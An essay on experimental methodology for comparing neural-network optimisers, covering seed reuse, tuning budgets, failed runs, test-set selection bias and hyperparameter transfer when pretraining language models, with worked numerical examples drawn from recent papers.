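The common design that needs the least compute uses one seed for each setting in the search and ten for the winner, so searching ten settings takes 20 runs. Schmidt and colleagues used this design, as did Balles and Hennig for their step sizes. Schmidt and colleagues call the occasional choice of a lucky seed "arguably a feature rather than a bug", because an optimiser that needs ten seeds per trial would be impractical for users too. This argument is good for a benchmark aimed at practitioners, but weaker if the question is which update rule is better at its best setting, because the search penalises an optimiser for noise as well as for poor performance.

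If the seed used to tune hyperparameters is also one of the final seeds, the final average will still be biased upwards, because the winning setting was chosen partly for its luck on that seed. In *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), the step-size searches mostly use seed 42, and the main results average three seeds that apparently include it. If luck raises the winning setting's score by 0.27 points on the search seed, it raises the three-seed average by 0.09. Averaging only the two new seeds would remove this bias but give a noisier estimate.

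Running several seeds at every grid point improves the choice of hyperparameters. In their comparison of SGD and Adam, Kunstner and colleagues ran three seeds for each step size, except on one fine-tuning task, and selected the step size whose worst seed had the lowest final training loss. This criterion favours settings that vary little between seeds. Suppose one setting has a mean accuracy of 93.0 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has a mean of 93.1 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The worst of three seeds is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, or 92.92 for the first setting and 92.76 for the second, so the first is usually selected despite its lower mean. Selecting by the worst seed also gives some protection against choosing a setting near the stability limit, where some seeds diverge.

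The scores from such a search are still too high if the reported result comes from the same runs. Using separate seeds for searching and reporting avoids this. In *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, Zhang and Liu (2026) studied which rules small networks learn under SGD with momentum, Adam and Muon. On four artificial tasks, they chose among five step sizes with seeds 11 and 12 and reported results from seeds 21 to 23. On one task, Adam led SGD by 0.28 points on average, but not on every seed, so the comparison was too close to call.

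In another part of the study, Zhang and Liu used seeds 42 to 44 for both tuning and the final runs. The networks had to learn parity, the product of several hidden signs. With ten signs, SGD reached 84.8 per cent, Adam 78.1 and Muon 75.0. The search covered seven step sizes for SGD, and its three final runs had a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Even if all seven step sizes were equally good and the luck of the chosen one carried over fully to the test data, that luck would add only about 1.35 × 1.9/√3, or 1.5 points. Reusing the seeds therefore cannot explain SGD's lead of 6.6 points over Adam. Muon's result is less certain because its best step size was the smallest one tried.

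Using separate seeds for tuning and evaluation matters more when training is less stable. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) reports that, on one simulated control task, the best settings from one search method did more than four times worse on new seeds. It also warns against reporting results on the tuning seeds for a new method but on new seeds for its competitors, which would unfairly favour the new method.

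### Dividing a fixed number of runs

If the number of search runs is fixed, using more seeds per setting means trying fewer settings. The right balance depends on how much results vary between settings compared with between seeds. The table shows the average true gain of the selected setting over a random one, assuming 30 runs, randomly drawn settings and a standard deviation of 0.2 points across seeds.

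| Settings × seeds | Gain if settings vary by 0.3 points | Gain if settings vary by 0.05 points |
|---|---|---|
| 30 × 1 | 0.51 points | 0.025 points |
| 15 × 2 | 0.47 | 0.029 |
| 10 × 3 | 0.43 | 0.031 |
| 6 × 5 | 0.36 | 0.031 |
| 3 × 10 | 0.25 | 0.026 |

If results vary more between settings than between seeds, it is better to try 30 settings once each than to repeat fewer settings. If the settings perform almost equally well, a few repeats help, but the choice of setting hardly matters. In both cases, the final score still needs to come from runs with fresh seeds.

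It makes sense to run every setting in a grid of step sizes with one seed and then repeat only the best ones. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) describes a procedure that runs one seed for every setting, then three seeds for the best three settings, then ten seeds for the best of those. With 20 settings this takes 39 runs, compared with 70 if every setting gets three seeds before the final ten.

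There is some evidence that this saving need not reduce quality. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) compares fixed sets of 1, 10 and 100 seeds with an adaptive search that gives more seeds to the most promising settings. Using 10 or 100 seeds was slower than using one but led to settings that worked better on new seeds. The adaptive search was fast, and its settings worked best. Those experiments tuned other kinds of algorithms, so the size of the benefit may differ for neural networks.

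An optimiser comparison should use the same staged procedure for every optimiser. If only the new method gets three seeds for its leading settings, its good settings are less likely than those of the other optimisers to be rejected because of an unlucky run.

### Scoring failed runs

A run whose loss becomes infinite has no usable score, and how the researcher handles it can decide which optimiser looks better. Suppose optimiser A reaches 93.0 per cent accuracy on eight of ten seeds and stays at 10 per cent, the level of guessing, on the other two. Optimiser B reaches 92.8 per cent on all ten.

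| Summary | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all runs | 76.4% | 92.8% |
| Mean of successful runs | 93.0% | 92.8% |
| Median of all runs | 93.0% | 92.8% |
| Share of failed runs | 20% | 0% |

A researcher who drops the failed runs without saying so would report that A is better. The mean of all runs favours B by 16 points, but almost all of that gap depends on the arbitrary score given to a failure. Reporting the mean of the successful runs together with the failure rate is more informative. A user who restarts every failed run of A needs 1.25 attempts on average for each success, and A's 0.2-point lead may or may not justify the extra runs.

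During the search, a failed seed should count as the worst possible score, so that a setting is not selected on its successful runs alone. Scoring each setting by its median over several seeds then allows an occasional failure, while scoring by the worst seed rejects any setting that fails once. Researchers need to choose between these rules before they see the results, because the choice can favour either an optimiser that fails occasionally or one that never does.

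The reported number of seeds should also include those that failed. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* reports that one of its results comes from two seeds because the third diverged. Zhang and Liu report that one of the 1,020 runs in their parity experiments had an infinite or undefined loss. That run used SGD with a step size of 0.2, but the search had selected 0.05 for that task, so the final average did not include the failure.

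## Choosing the winning setting by test accuracy

If a researcher picks the step size by test accuracy, the winning step size may lead partly because it happens to suit the particular images in the test set. Its test score is therefore too high on average, which is a form of selection bias. Balles and Hennig chose their step sizes this way, and at least two optimiser papers from 2026 do the same on some or all of their workloads.

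The bias may benefit every optimiser equally, in which case it does not distort the comparison. Whether the benefit is equal depends on how noisy the scores are and how many settings were tried for each optimiser.

### Sampling error on 10,000 images

If a network classifies a share a of all possible images correctly, its score on n randomly drawn test images has a standard error of

√(a(1 − a)/n)

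The standard error of a 90 per cent accuracy measured on 10,000 test images is 0.3 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval therefore extends about 0.6 points on either side of the score, which is more than many published gaps between optimisers.

Much of this error cancels when two networks are scored on the same images. For example, a test set with unusually many blurred photographs lowers both scores. The difference between the scores depends only on the images that exactly one network classifies correctly. If there are d of these and the two scores are close, the standard error of the difference is approximately √d/n.

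| Images on which exactly one network is right | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| 1,800 (unrelated errors) | 0.42 points |
| 600 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 0.14 |

The first row shows what would happen if two networks with 90 per cent accuracy made unrelated errors, but real networks tend to fail on the same difficult images. Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks averaged 94.42 per cent accuracy when trained for 64 passes through the data. The published figures imply that, when two networks were trained with the same settings, one was right and the other wrong on roughly 420 of the 10,000 test images. If their errors had been unrelated, this would have happened on about 1,050.

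### What fresh seeds leave behind

Rerunning the winning setting with new seeds corrects for a lucky seed, but not for a setting that happens to suit the test images, because the researcher scores the new runs on the same images.

Let p(x) be the share of seeds with which a setting classifies image x correctly. The variance of a single score then splits into two parts:

a(1 − a)/n = (average of p(1 − p))/n + (variance of p)/n

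The first term on the right comes from the seed and shrinks as the researcher averages more runs. The second comes from the draw of test images and stays the same however many runs there are. Jordan's figures give these standard deviations:

| Source of error | One seed | Average of ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.145 points | 0.046 points |
| Draw of test images | 0.178 | 0.178 |
| Both together | 0.230 | 0.184 |

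Jordan also tested whether a lucky seed produces a better network by splitting the CIFAR-10 test set into two halves of 5,000 images and scoring 60,000 runs on both. The best quarter of runs on one half would have been about 0.26 points above average there, but they were only 0.02 points above average on the other half. Jordan estimated that the networks' true accuracy varied between seeds by 0.033 points, although their scores on the full test set varied by 0.149.

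This did not hold for every kind of training. After only four passes through the data, true accuracy varied by 0.52 points, so a run that scored well usually was better. For fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, true accuracy varied by an estimated 0.21 points in the base version and 2.08 in the large version. Picking the best of several seeds is therefore useful when training is unstable, but for a fully trained image network the choice mostly reflects noise.

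When comparing step sizes, the luck that survives new seeds is the part specific to each step size, since luck shared by all of them cancels. Suppose that seven step sizes are equally good, the seed adds noise of 0.15 points, and each step size has its own luck with the test images, with a standard deviation of 0.07 points. Using the expected maximum for seven settings, the winner's average excess over its true accuracy is:

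| How the researcher scores the winner | Search with one seed per step size | Search with ten seeds per step size |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the search itself | 0.22 points | 0.11 points |
| Many new seeds, same test images | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Many new seeds, new test images | 0 | 0 |

Using more seeds in the search makes the winning score more accurate, but it doubles the bias that remains after rerunning the winner. With less noise from the seed, luck with the test images has more influence on which step size wins. The bias is small with seven step sizes and 10,000 test images. With 1,000 test images, the luck specific to each step size would be about three times as large.

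### The highest accuracy during a run

Balles and Hennig's criterion is the highest test accuracy reached during a run. The researcher therefore selects twice, first the best moment of each run and then the best run. The first selection raises the measured accuracy most for runs with noisy accuracy curves.

Suppose that two optimisers have stopped improving and the researcher measures each of them ten more times. Optimiser A has an average accuracy of 92.0 per cent and fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Optimiser B averages 92.2 per cent and fluctuates by 0.1. If the measurements are independent, the highest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

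| Optimiser | Average accuracy | Expected highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| B | 92.2% | 92.4% |

A appears 0.4 points better although it is 0.2 points worse on average. The effect is weaker when consecutive measurements are similar, as they usually are, and stronger when measurements are more frequent. With 100 independent measurements, A's expected maximum would be 93.3 per cent.

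This criterion can also change which step size is chosen for a single optimiser. Large constant step sizes usually make the weights fluctuate more, and so the accuracy does too. Lowering the step size towards zero reduces these fluctuations near the end of training, so the criterion is especially likely to distort a comparison between a constant step size and a decaying one.

Some of the fluctuation may be real, and a practitioner may reasonably want to keep the best checkpoint (a saved version of the network). A fair way to do this is to choose the checkpoint by its validation score and measure test accuracy only on that checkpoint. The other simple option is to score every run at its last step.

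### The defence that every method follows the same rule

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Order Explicit Hessian Imitation Method for Large-Scale Supervised Machine Learning*, defend choosing hyperparameters on test data. They acknowledge that it may affect absolute performance, but argue that "the relative improvements between methods remain valid" because they used an identical tuning setting for every optimiser.

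Write k for the number of settings close enough to the best to win by luck, σ for the noise in their scores, and m_k for the expected maximum of k standard normal values. If a researcher reports the winning scores directly, the expected gap between optimisers A and B is roughly

true gap + m_k(A) σ_A − m_k(B) σ_B

The last two terms cancel if both optimisers have the same number of competitive settings and equally noisy scores. The defence is then correct on average, although luck can still affect any single comparison.

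In the following examples, A and B are equally good. B's scores have a noise of 0.2 points throughout.

| Situation | Bias for A | Bias for B | A's false lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven competitive settings each, equal noise | 0.27 points | 0.27 points | 0 |
| A has 30 competitive settings, B has seven | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.14 points |
| Seven each, but A is twice as noisy | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| The same grid of seven, but only two of B's values are competitive | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

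The last case can arise even when the grids are identical. An optimiser that works over a wide range of step sizes has more chances to win by luck than one that works over a narrow range. Tolerance to step size is a real advantage, but the inflated score makes it look like higher accuracy.

Applying the same selection rule to both optimisers in the final search, with seven step sizes each, does not correct for earlier work. If researchers spent months improving a new optimiser while watching its accuracy on the same test set, the new method has effectively had many more trials than Adam.

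### LEHI and a score that penalises fluctuation

Zhu and colleagues propose LEHI, which resembles Adam, except that its denominator uses the squared gradients of a second, specially constructed loss. These squared gradients are meant to approximate the curvature of the original loss.

Zhu and colleagues first searched step sizes with one seed, then ran the best candidates with two more. They selected by test results on all their workloads except Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, where they used a validation set. Instead of the best moment of a run, they scored its last few epochs (passes through the data). For accuracy, the score is

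mean − 2 × standard deviation

and for a loss they added the two standard deviations instead. This removes the advantage of noisy curves but introduces the opposite preference. A step size with a slightly better average can lose because its results fluctuate more from one epoch to the next.

The paper's tables are detailed enough to choose the winning setting again using the mean alone. Doing so leaves LEHI's step size unchanged on the four smaller workloads but improves some of the results for Adam and AdamW. UCI Protein is a small regression task with protein data.

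| Workload and score | LEHI | Adam, as selected | Adam, by mean | AdamW, as selected | AdamW, by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Protein, loss | 0.2446 | 0.2468 | **0.2442** | 0.2516 | 0.2516 |
| MNIST, accuracy | 97.34% | 97.31% | 97.31% | 97.30% | **97.35%** |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | **91.95%** | 91.61% | 91.66% | 91.47% | 91.60% |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | **69.35%** | 69.04% | 69.04% | 69.05% | 69.05% |

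Bold figures mark the best result when settings are chosen by their mean. With this change, LEHI loses its narrow lead on two of the four workloads, and its lead over AdamW on CIFAR-10 falls from 0.48 to 0.34 points. The original rule was the same for every optimiser, but it still affected the comparison because it excluded step sizes for Adam and AdamW that were better on average but noisier.

Preferring a stable curve is legitimate if users care about stability. The gaps are also too small to settle the ranking. Zhu and colleagues report standard deviations across epochs, not across seeds. With three seeds and a standard deviation of 0.2 points between seeds, a gap would have to exceed about 0.45 points to be significant.

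The Penn Treebank result is stronger evidence for LEHI. With step sizes chosen on the validation set, LEHI's mean test loss was 3.73, compared with 3.82 for Sophia-G (which also uses curvature estimates) and 3.92 for both Adam and AdamW. Its lead over Adam was 0.19 on the validation set and 0.18 on the test set, so selection bias explains very little of it.

The largest experiment trained a language model with about 1.2 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Here the seed mattered far more than the draw of test data. On the first seed, AdamW with a step size of 0.03 had a test loss of 6.515, the lowest of any optimiser. LEHI's best was 6.652. Averaged over three seeds, AdamW's loss at that step size rose to 7.104, so the two new seeds averaged about 7.4. Zhu and colleagues therefore used a much smaller step size for AdamW, which gave a loss of 6.819, and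 LEHI came out ahead at 6.649, whereas a search using only the first seed would have picked AdamW as the winner.

Their grids on this workload also differed. After a shared coarse search, Adam and AdamW each received four more step sizes, while LEHI and Sophia-G received two. This difference gave Adam and AdamW more chances of a lucky test score, so it cannot explain LEHI's lead.

### EvE with test and validation selection

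In *EvE*, Raj and Deb (2026) also selected step sizes by test results, but then repeated the selection with validation data. EvE (Evolutionary Explorer) keeps four versions of a network's weights and combines them to propose a new one. If the proposal does not improve on the version it would replace, EvE refines it with a few steps of Adam. The aim is a quick indication of which settings are promising, with some loss of final quality.

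Raj and Deb compared EvE with eight other optimisers, including Adam and SGD with momentum. They ran each one with the same five step sizes and five seeds. The three tasks were MNIST and two fine-tuning tasks for a language model with 1.5 billion parameters: Alpaca (instructions with example answers) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The main results use the step size with the best average test score. Raj and Deb could redo this choice on the validation data from saved runs, without new training.

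| Task | Optimisers with the same step size under both rules | EvE's step size, by test and by validation | EvE's test result, by test and by validation | Largest change for another optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 of 9 | 0.001 and 0.001 | 97.03% and 97.03% | 0.12 points |
| Alpaca | 7 of 9 | 0.0003 and 0.0003 | loss 1.240 and 1.240 | 0.002 |
| GSM8K | 7 of 9 | 0.01 and 0.0001 | loss 0.640 and 0.654 | 0.0004 |

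The conclusions do not change on MNIST and Alpaca. On MNIST, EvE was about one accuracy point behind the Adam variants, a much larger gap than the 0.12 points by which the selection rule could change any other optimiser's accuracy.

On GSM8K, EvE's chosen step size fell by a factor of 100, and its test loss went from about 9 to about 11 per cent above the other optimisers'. Raj and Deb point out that two of their findings hold only with test selection: EvE needs a far larger step size than most of the others on GSM8K, and it lags less there than on Alpaca.

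These results directly test the defence that selecting by test loss is fair if the same rule applies to every optimiser. For a fixed set of runs, selecting by test loss cannot raise the reported test loss. The same rule applied to all nine optimisers, but on GSM8K it lowered EvE's loss by 0.014 and no other optimiser's by more than 0.0004. EvE's test loss also varied most between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.016, while every other optimiser's was below 0.005.

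Part of the 0.014 may be a real difference between the step sizes. The validation loss on the fine-tuning tasks came from only 16 examples and the test loss from 64, so selecting by validation loss could easily have led to a worse step size. With five seeds at each step size, the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors if the runs are independent, so the data barely distinguish two step sizes that differ by a factor of 100. Reporting that both work about equally well would be more informative than naming either as the best.

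The small validation set also affected the choice of checkpoint, because each run kept the weights with the lowest validation loss. When Raj and Deb extended a single EvE run on GSM8K from a budget of 900 to 30,000, it returned the same weights as before, because no later checkpoint had scored better on the 16 validation examples. The checkpoint rule kept test data out of the decision, but with so few examples it is hard to know whether the later weights were really worse.

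### How much harm reused test sets do

Researchers disagree about how much selection bias matters in practice. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, argue that low variance is at least as important in a selection criterion as unbiasedness. If the criterion is noisy, a search can overfit to the noise, just as a network can overfit to its training examples. They show that this overfitting makes some common evaluation methods unreliable, and that it can affect any criterion computed from limited data.

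Later studies of large public benchmarks were more reassuring. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), examined more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where participants submit predictions. Participants could repeatedly check their scores on one held-out dataset, which determined a public ranking. A separate test set, used only once, determined the final ranking. The researchers compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

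In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures closely. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models ranked in largely the same order. The drop probably occurred because the new images were slightly harder, not because years of reuse had inflated the old scores.

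*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) offers an explanation for this robustness. ImageNet models agree in their predictions to a surprising degree, and the paper proves that such similarity limits overfitting to the test set. As with the cancellation between step sizes, if models mostly fail on the same images, chance affects their scores in much the same way, so picking the highest score gains little from luck.

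These findings are compatible with Cawley and Talbot's warning because they concern larger differences between models. If 1,000 equally good models had a true accuracy of 90 per cent and made unrelated errors on 10,000 test images, the best score would be about one point above that accuracy. If the models' scores had a correlation of 0.6, the excess would be about 0.6 points. This bias hardly affects a ranking of models several points apart, but it could decide a comparison between two optimisers that differ by 0.3 points.

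Choosing among eight step sizes produces a much smaller bias than choosing among 1,000 models, so test selection alone rarely explains a gap of a full percentage point on a large test set. Choi and colleagues replaced the original selection rule with a validation set in the VGG experiment of Wilson and colleagues, and the results did not change. Test selection becomes a serious concern when the gap is a few tenths of a point, the test set is small, or one optimiser had many more trials.

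### Remedies and what they cost

For CIFAR-10, a researcher could set aside 5,000 of the 50,000 training images as a validation split and use them to choose the step size and the checkpoint. This requires no extra runs, but each network trains on 10 per cent less data. The choice is also noisier than one made on the 10,000 test images. If one network is right and the other wrong on 6 per cent of images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is 0.35 percentage points on 5,000 images, compared with 0.24 on 10,000. The researcher may therefore choose a slightly worse step size, but the search will not inflate its test score.

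Once the search is over, the researcher can return the validation images to the training set and do the final runs on all 50,000 images. This adds no runs if the plan already included runs with fresh seeds for the winning setting. However, the best step size for 45,000 images may not be quite the best for 50,000, and one pass through the data now takes about 11 per cent more steps. With no validation set left for choosing a checkpoint, the researcher must also fix the length of the run beforehand. Every optimiser in the comparison should follow the same procedure.

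With **nested splits**, the researcher divides the data into, say, five parts. Each part serves once as the test set, while the researcher runs a complete search for the step size on the other four. With eight step sizes and one final run per part, this takes 5 × (8 + 1) = 45 runs, compared with nine for a single split. If each search also uses five-fold cross-validation, which rotates the validation data in the same way, the total is 5 × (8 × 5 + 1) = 205 runs.

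The advantage of nested splits is that the result includes the variation caused by the search. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation*, a textbook chapter on choosing input variables, explains that resampling cannot measure the effect of a selection step that takes place outside it. The same applies to choosing a step size. Nested splits are practical for small networks but usually require too much compute for large ones.

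**Dividing the test set.** A researcher who saved every network's predictions can partly correct a finished experiment without any more training. They choose the step size on half of the test images and score it on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two results. If the two halves lead to different step sizes, the average describes the tuning procedure rather than a single setting. This method cannot undo decisions that researchers made earlier while looking at the whole test set.

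The cleanest check is a fresh test set, used once after every decision is final. New data can be expensive to collect and label, and they may differ from the original data in ways that affect the results. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet with identical hyperparameters and estimated how much their true accuracy varied. The standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points on the usual images, 0.071 on new images collected by Recht and colleagues, and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. A comparison on unfamiliar data may therefore need more seeds.

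For most optimiser comparisons, the best compromise is to choose settings on a validation split and then rerun the chosen settings with fresh seeds. This takes little extra compute and removes the need to argue that every optimiser benefited equally from the test set.

### When training loss is the right criterion

A researcher who wants to know which optimiser lowers the training loss fastest should choose step sizes by training loss. Test accuracy also depends on how well the network generalises, so the step size with the best test accuracy may lower the training loss more slowly than another.

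Kunstner and colleagues chose this criterion because they wanted to understand why SGD makes so little progress on some language workloads. They put the results on held-out data in an appendix. Their experiments used batches as large as the whole training set, and networks trained with large batches are known to need further tuning and regularisation (techniques that discourage a network from memorising its examples) to generalise well. Selecting by validation accuracy would have mixed those effects with the one they were studying.

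The choice of criterion can reverse a result. In this invented example, each optimiser has two step sizes:

| Optimiser and step size | Final training loss | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A, small | 0.02 | 92.0% |
| A, large | 0.06 | 93.5% |
| B, small | 0.03 | 92.8% |
| B, large | 0.05 | 93.2% |

A researcher who selects step sizes by training loss will choose the small ones and find that A has the lower loss, at 0.02 against 0.03 for B. Selecting by validation accuracy favours the large ones, and A again does better, with 93.5 per cent against 93.2. But a researcher who selects by validation accuracy and then compares training losses will find 0.06 for A and 0.05 for B, and wrongly conclude that B is better at minimising training loss. It is also a mistake to select by training loss and then compare accuracies, which gives 92.0 per cent for A and 92.8 for B.

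Both kinds of mismatch occur in published comparisons. In the AdaBound comparison, Luo and colleagues tuned the established methods by training loss but judged them largely on test performance. Balles and Hennig found that Adam had a lower training loss than M-SGD on CIFAR-100, but they had not tuned either method to minimise training loss. Their result describes the networks a practitioner would have kept, but it does not establish that Adam can lower the training loss further than M-SGD can.

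Selecting by training loss avoids favouring a setting that happened to do well on the test images. The winner may still have had a lucky seed, so it should be rerun with new ones. The training loss must also be comparable across runs. Dropout raises the loss while it is active, and weight decay usually keeps the loss from falling as far, so a search that can vary these settings will tend to turn them off, even when they help on new data. A researcher interested in optimisation should therefore fix them in advance and measure the loss with dropout off, on the same training examples for every optimiser.

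Training speed can also mean the time needed to reach a useful target accuracy on new data, as in AlgoPerf. A researcher who measures speed this way should choose the setting that reaches the target soonest, which may differ from the one with the best final accuracy.

Even on held-out data, a lower loss may not mean more correct answers. Raj and Deb chose step sizes for GSM8K by test loss, which measures how closely a model predicts the text of the reference answers. They then counted how many of the 1,319 test problems each model solved, accepting a correct answer in any recognisable format. The original model solved 73.5 per cent. After fine-tuning with a budget of 900, the Adam model solved 59.4 per cent and the EvE model 54.4 per cent, with one run each. Raj and Deb suggest that a model can lower its loss by imitating the form of the answers without getting better at arithmetic. For a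 user who wants correct answers, the share of validation problems solved would have been a better criterion than the loss, and would have shown that neither fine-tuned model was worth using.

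## Tuning when full-length runs are expensive

Pretraining a language model means training it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. The computation for one run is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. A common run length is 20 tokens per weight, the Chinchilla ratio. At that ratio, a model with ten times as many weights trains on ten times as many tokens, so it takes about 100 times as much computation.

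A full grid with several seeds quickly takes too much computation. One run of a model with 1.2 billion weights at eight times the Chinchilla ratio takes about as much computation as 680 runs of a 130-million-weight model at the Chinchilla ratio itself. Trying eight step sizes with three seeds for each of eleven optimisers would take 264 of these large runs. Researchers therefore tune on smaller models or shorter runs and carry the settings over, though these settings may suit one optimiser better than another.

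*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Kaiyue Wen and colleagues, September 2025, revised October 2026) describes a three-phase procedure for tuning when full-length runs are expensive. It compares eleven optimisers on models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion weights, mostly at one to eight times the Chinchilla ratio.

### Changing one hyperparameter at a time

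The first phase is coordinate descent, which tunes one hyperparameter at a time. For AdamW, Wen and colleagues searched over the step size, weight decay, warm-up, β₁, β₂, ε, gradient clipping and batch size. They started from settings close to those in the paper that introduced each optimiser, then followed these steps:

1. Pick one hyperparameter and hold all the others at their current best values.
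2. Try every value on its grid.
3. Adopt a new value if it lowers the validation loss by more than 0.003.
4. Move on to the next hyperparameter, and keep making passes until no change helps by that much.

With eight hyperparameters and four values each, a full grid has 65,536 combinations, but one pass of coordinate descent needs 24 runs after the first. In an example with AdamW on a 300-million-weight model, the starting settings gave a loss of 3.298. Doubling the warm-up to 2,000 steps lowered it to 3.282, and halving the batch to 128 sequences lowered it to 3.263. The step size of 0.008 and the weight decay of 0.1 stayed at their starting values.

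Coordinate descent can miss improvements that require two changes at once. For example, a large ε in Adam needs a much larger step size, so the search would reject an increase in either one alone. The outcome therefore depends on the starting point, which favours optimisers whose inventors published good settings.

### Retuning only what changes with scale

Wen and colleagues ran the full search on the three smaller models at the Chinchilla ratio, and on the smallest model at two, four and eight times that ratio. If one value of a hyperparameter appeared in a configuration within 0.0064 of the best loss in each of these six cases, they fixed the hyperparameter at that value. In the second phase, they retuned only the other hyperparameters, on the 300- and 520-million-weight models at the longer run lengths.

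The number of hyperparameters left to retune varied between optimisers. Lion bases its updates on the sign of the averaged gradient. Soap runs Adam in rotated coordinates derived from Shampoo, and Kron also rescales gradients with matrices.

| Optimiser | Hyperparameters that needed retuning |
|---|---|
| AdamW | Step size, warm-up, weight decay, batch size |
| NAdamW | Step size, warm-up |
| Lion | Step size, β₂ |
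| Soap | Step size, warm-up, size of the matrix blocks |
| Muon | Step size |
| Kron | Step size |

By this test, AdamW's β₁, β₂, ε and clipping carry over between model sizes and run lengths, as do all of Muon's and Kron's hyperparameters except the step size. But the test is fairly lenient, because a fixed value can pass even if it raises the loss by up to 0.0064, which is more than some of the gaps between optimisers in the final results.

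### Extrapolating to 1.2 billion weights

The first two phases gave each optimiser's best settings for twelve combinations of model size and run length. In the third phase, Wen and colleagues fitted a formula to the best values of each sensitive hyperparameter h:

h(N, D) = c N⁻ᵃ D⁻ᵇ + d

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and a, b, c and d are fitted constants. They used the formula to predict settings for the largest model, then rounded them to values on their grid.

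To check the predictions, they ran the full search for AdamW on the largest model at the Chinchilla ratio. The predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. Copying the step size from a smaller model would have been a disaster:

| AdamW's step size, 1.2 billion weights | Final loss |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | 2.905 |
| 0.004 | 2.916 |
| 0.008 (best value in the 300-million-weight example) | 7.347 |

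Only AdamW received this check. The published results for the largest model at the Chinchilla ratio list 20 settings for AdamW, two for Muon and one each for NAdamW and Soap. Soap's single run ended at 2.940, well behind AdamW, although Soap was ahead of AdamW at every longer run length. A badly predicted setting or an unlucky run could explain this.

### How much of the reported speed-up came from weak baselines

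Many papers on new optimisers had used an AdamW baseline taken from GPT-3, with a step size of 0.0006. Wen and colleagues found that tuning the step size alone could make this baseline train up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million weights. Several of those papers had reported a twofold speed-up for their own optimiser.

A baseline tuned for one piece of software can also be badly tuned for another. The original experiments with the optimiser Sophia used software that did not fully shuffle the training text, and AdamW's best step size was much lower with that software than with full shuffling. In the new comparison, Sophia was not significantly faster than AdamW on models below 500 million weights.

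Sharing settings between optimisers causes similar errors. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion, 0.5 for Kron and 0.1 for AdamW. Kron beat AdamW only with the higher weight decay, so a comparison that fixed it at the usual 0.1 would have wrongly ranked AdamW above Kron.

Wen and colleagues measured an optimiser's speed by how many tokens AdamW would need to match its loss. For each model size, they fitted a curve to AdamW's losses at different run lengths. If an optimiser reaches some loss after 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion according to the curve, the speed-up is 1.3. No optimiser exceeded 1.4, and the fastest ones all used matrices to rescale the gradient. On the largest model, their speed-up fell to about 1.1.

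The losses behind these ratios show which differences are large enough to trust. Mars is a variant of AdamW designed to make updates less noisy.

| Optimiser | 130 million weights, 1× Chinchilla | 130 million, 8× | 520 million, 1× | 520 million, 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 3.464 | 3.240 | 3.073 | 2.900 |
| Soap | 3.487 | 3.240 | 3.079 | 2.899 |
| Kron | 3.492 | 3.239 | 3.084 | 2.900 |
| NAdamW | 3.531 | 3.251 | 3.100 | 2.907 |
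| Mars | 3.537 | 3.247 | 3.101 | 2.906 |
| Lion | 3.552 | 3.252 | 3.108 | 2.915 |

At the Chinchilla ratio, Muon leads NAdamW by 0.067 on the smallest model and by 0.027 on the 520-million-weight model. Small language models typically vary by a few thousandths between seeds, so luck is unlikely to explain either gap. Wen and colleagues also conclude that Soap and Kron overtake Muon at eight times the ratio, but the differences behind that conclusion are about 0.001 in this table, and a new seed could easily reverse them.

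### The precision of the 1.1 figure

On the largest model, the gaps are small at every run length except the shortest:

| Optimiser | 1× Chinchilla | 2× | 4× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.905 | 2.836 | 2.787 | 2.752 |
| NAdamW | 2.902 | 2.833 | 2.785 | 2.749 |
| Soap | 2.940 | 2.829 | 2.783 | 2.749 |
| Muon | 2.886 | 2.827 | 2.780 | 2.748 |

At 8×, Muon's loss is 0.004 lower than AdamW's. According to a formula that Wen and colleagues fitted to AdamW's losses across model sizes, AdamW would need about 8 per cent more text to match Muon, which agrees with their estimated speed-up of 1.1. But they tried only one setting for each optimiser at this length, predicted from smaller models. If AdamW's predicted setting raised its loss by 0.003, the most that the check at the shorter length allows, the speed-up would be only about 1.02. If Muon's setting raised its loss by that amount instead,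 the speed-up would be about 1.14.

The results for the largest model give one loss per setting, with no spread over seeds. If the loss of a single run has a standard deviation of 0.003 across seeds, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.0042. Chance could then easily explain Muon's lead at 8×, but not its lead of 0.019 at 1×.

These speed-ups are also measured in tokens, not training time. Matrix-based optimisers do more computation per step, though Wen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a good implementation keeps the extra time below 10 per cent. An overhead close to that limit would cancel the entire speed-up on the largest model.

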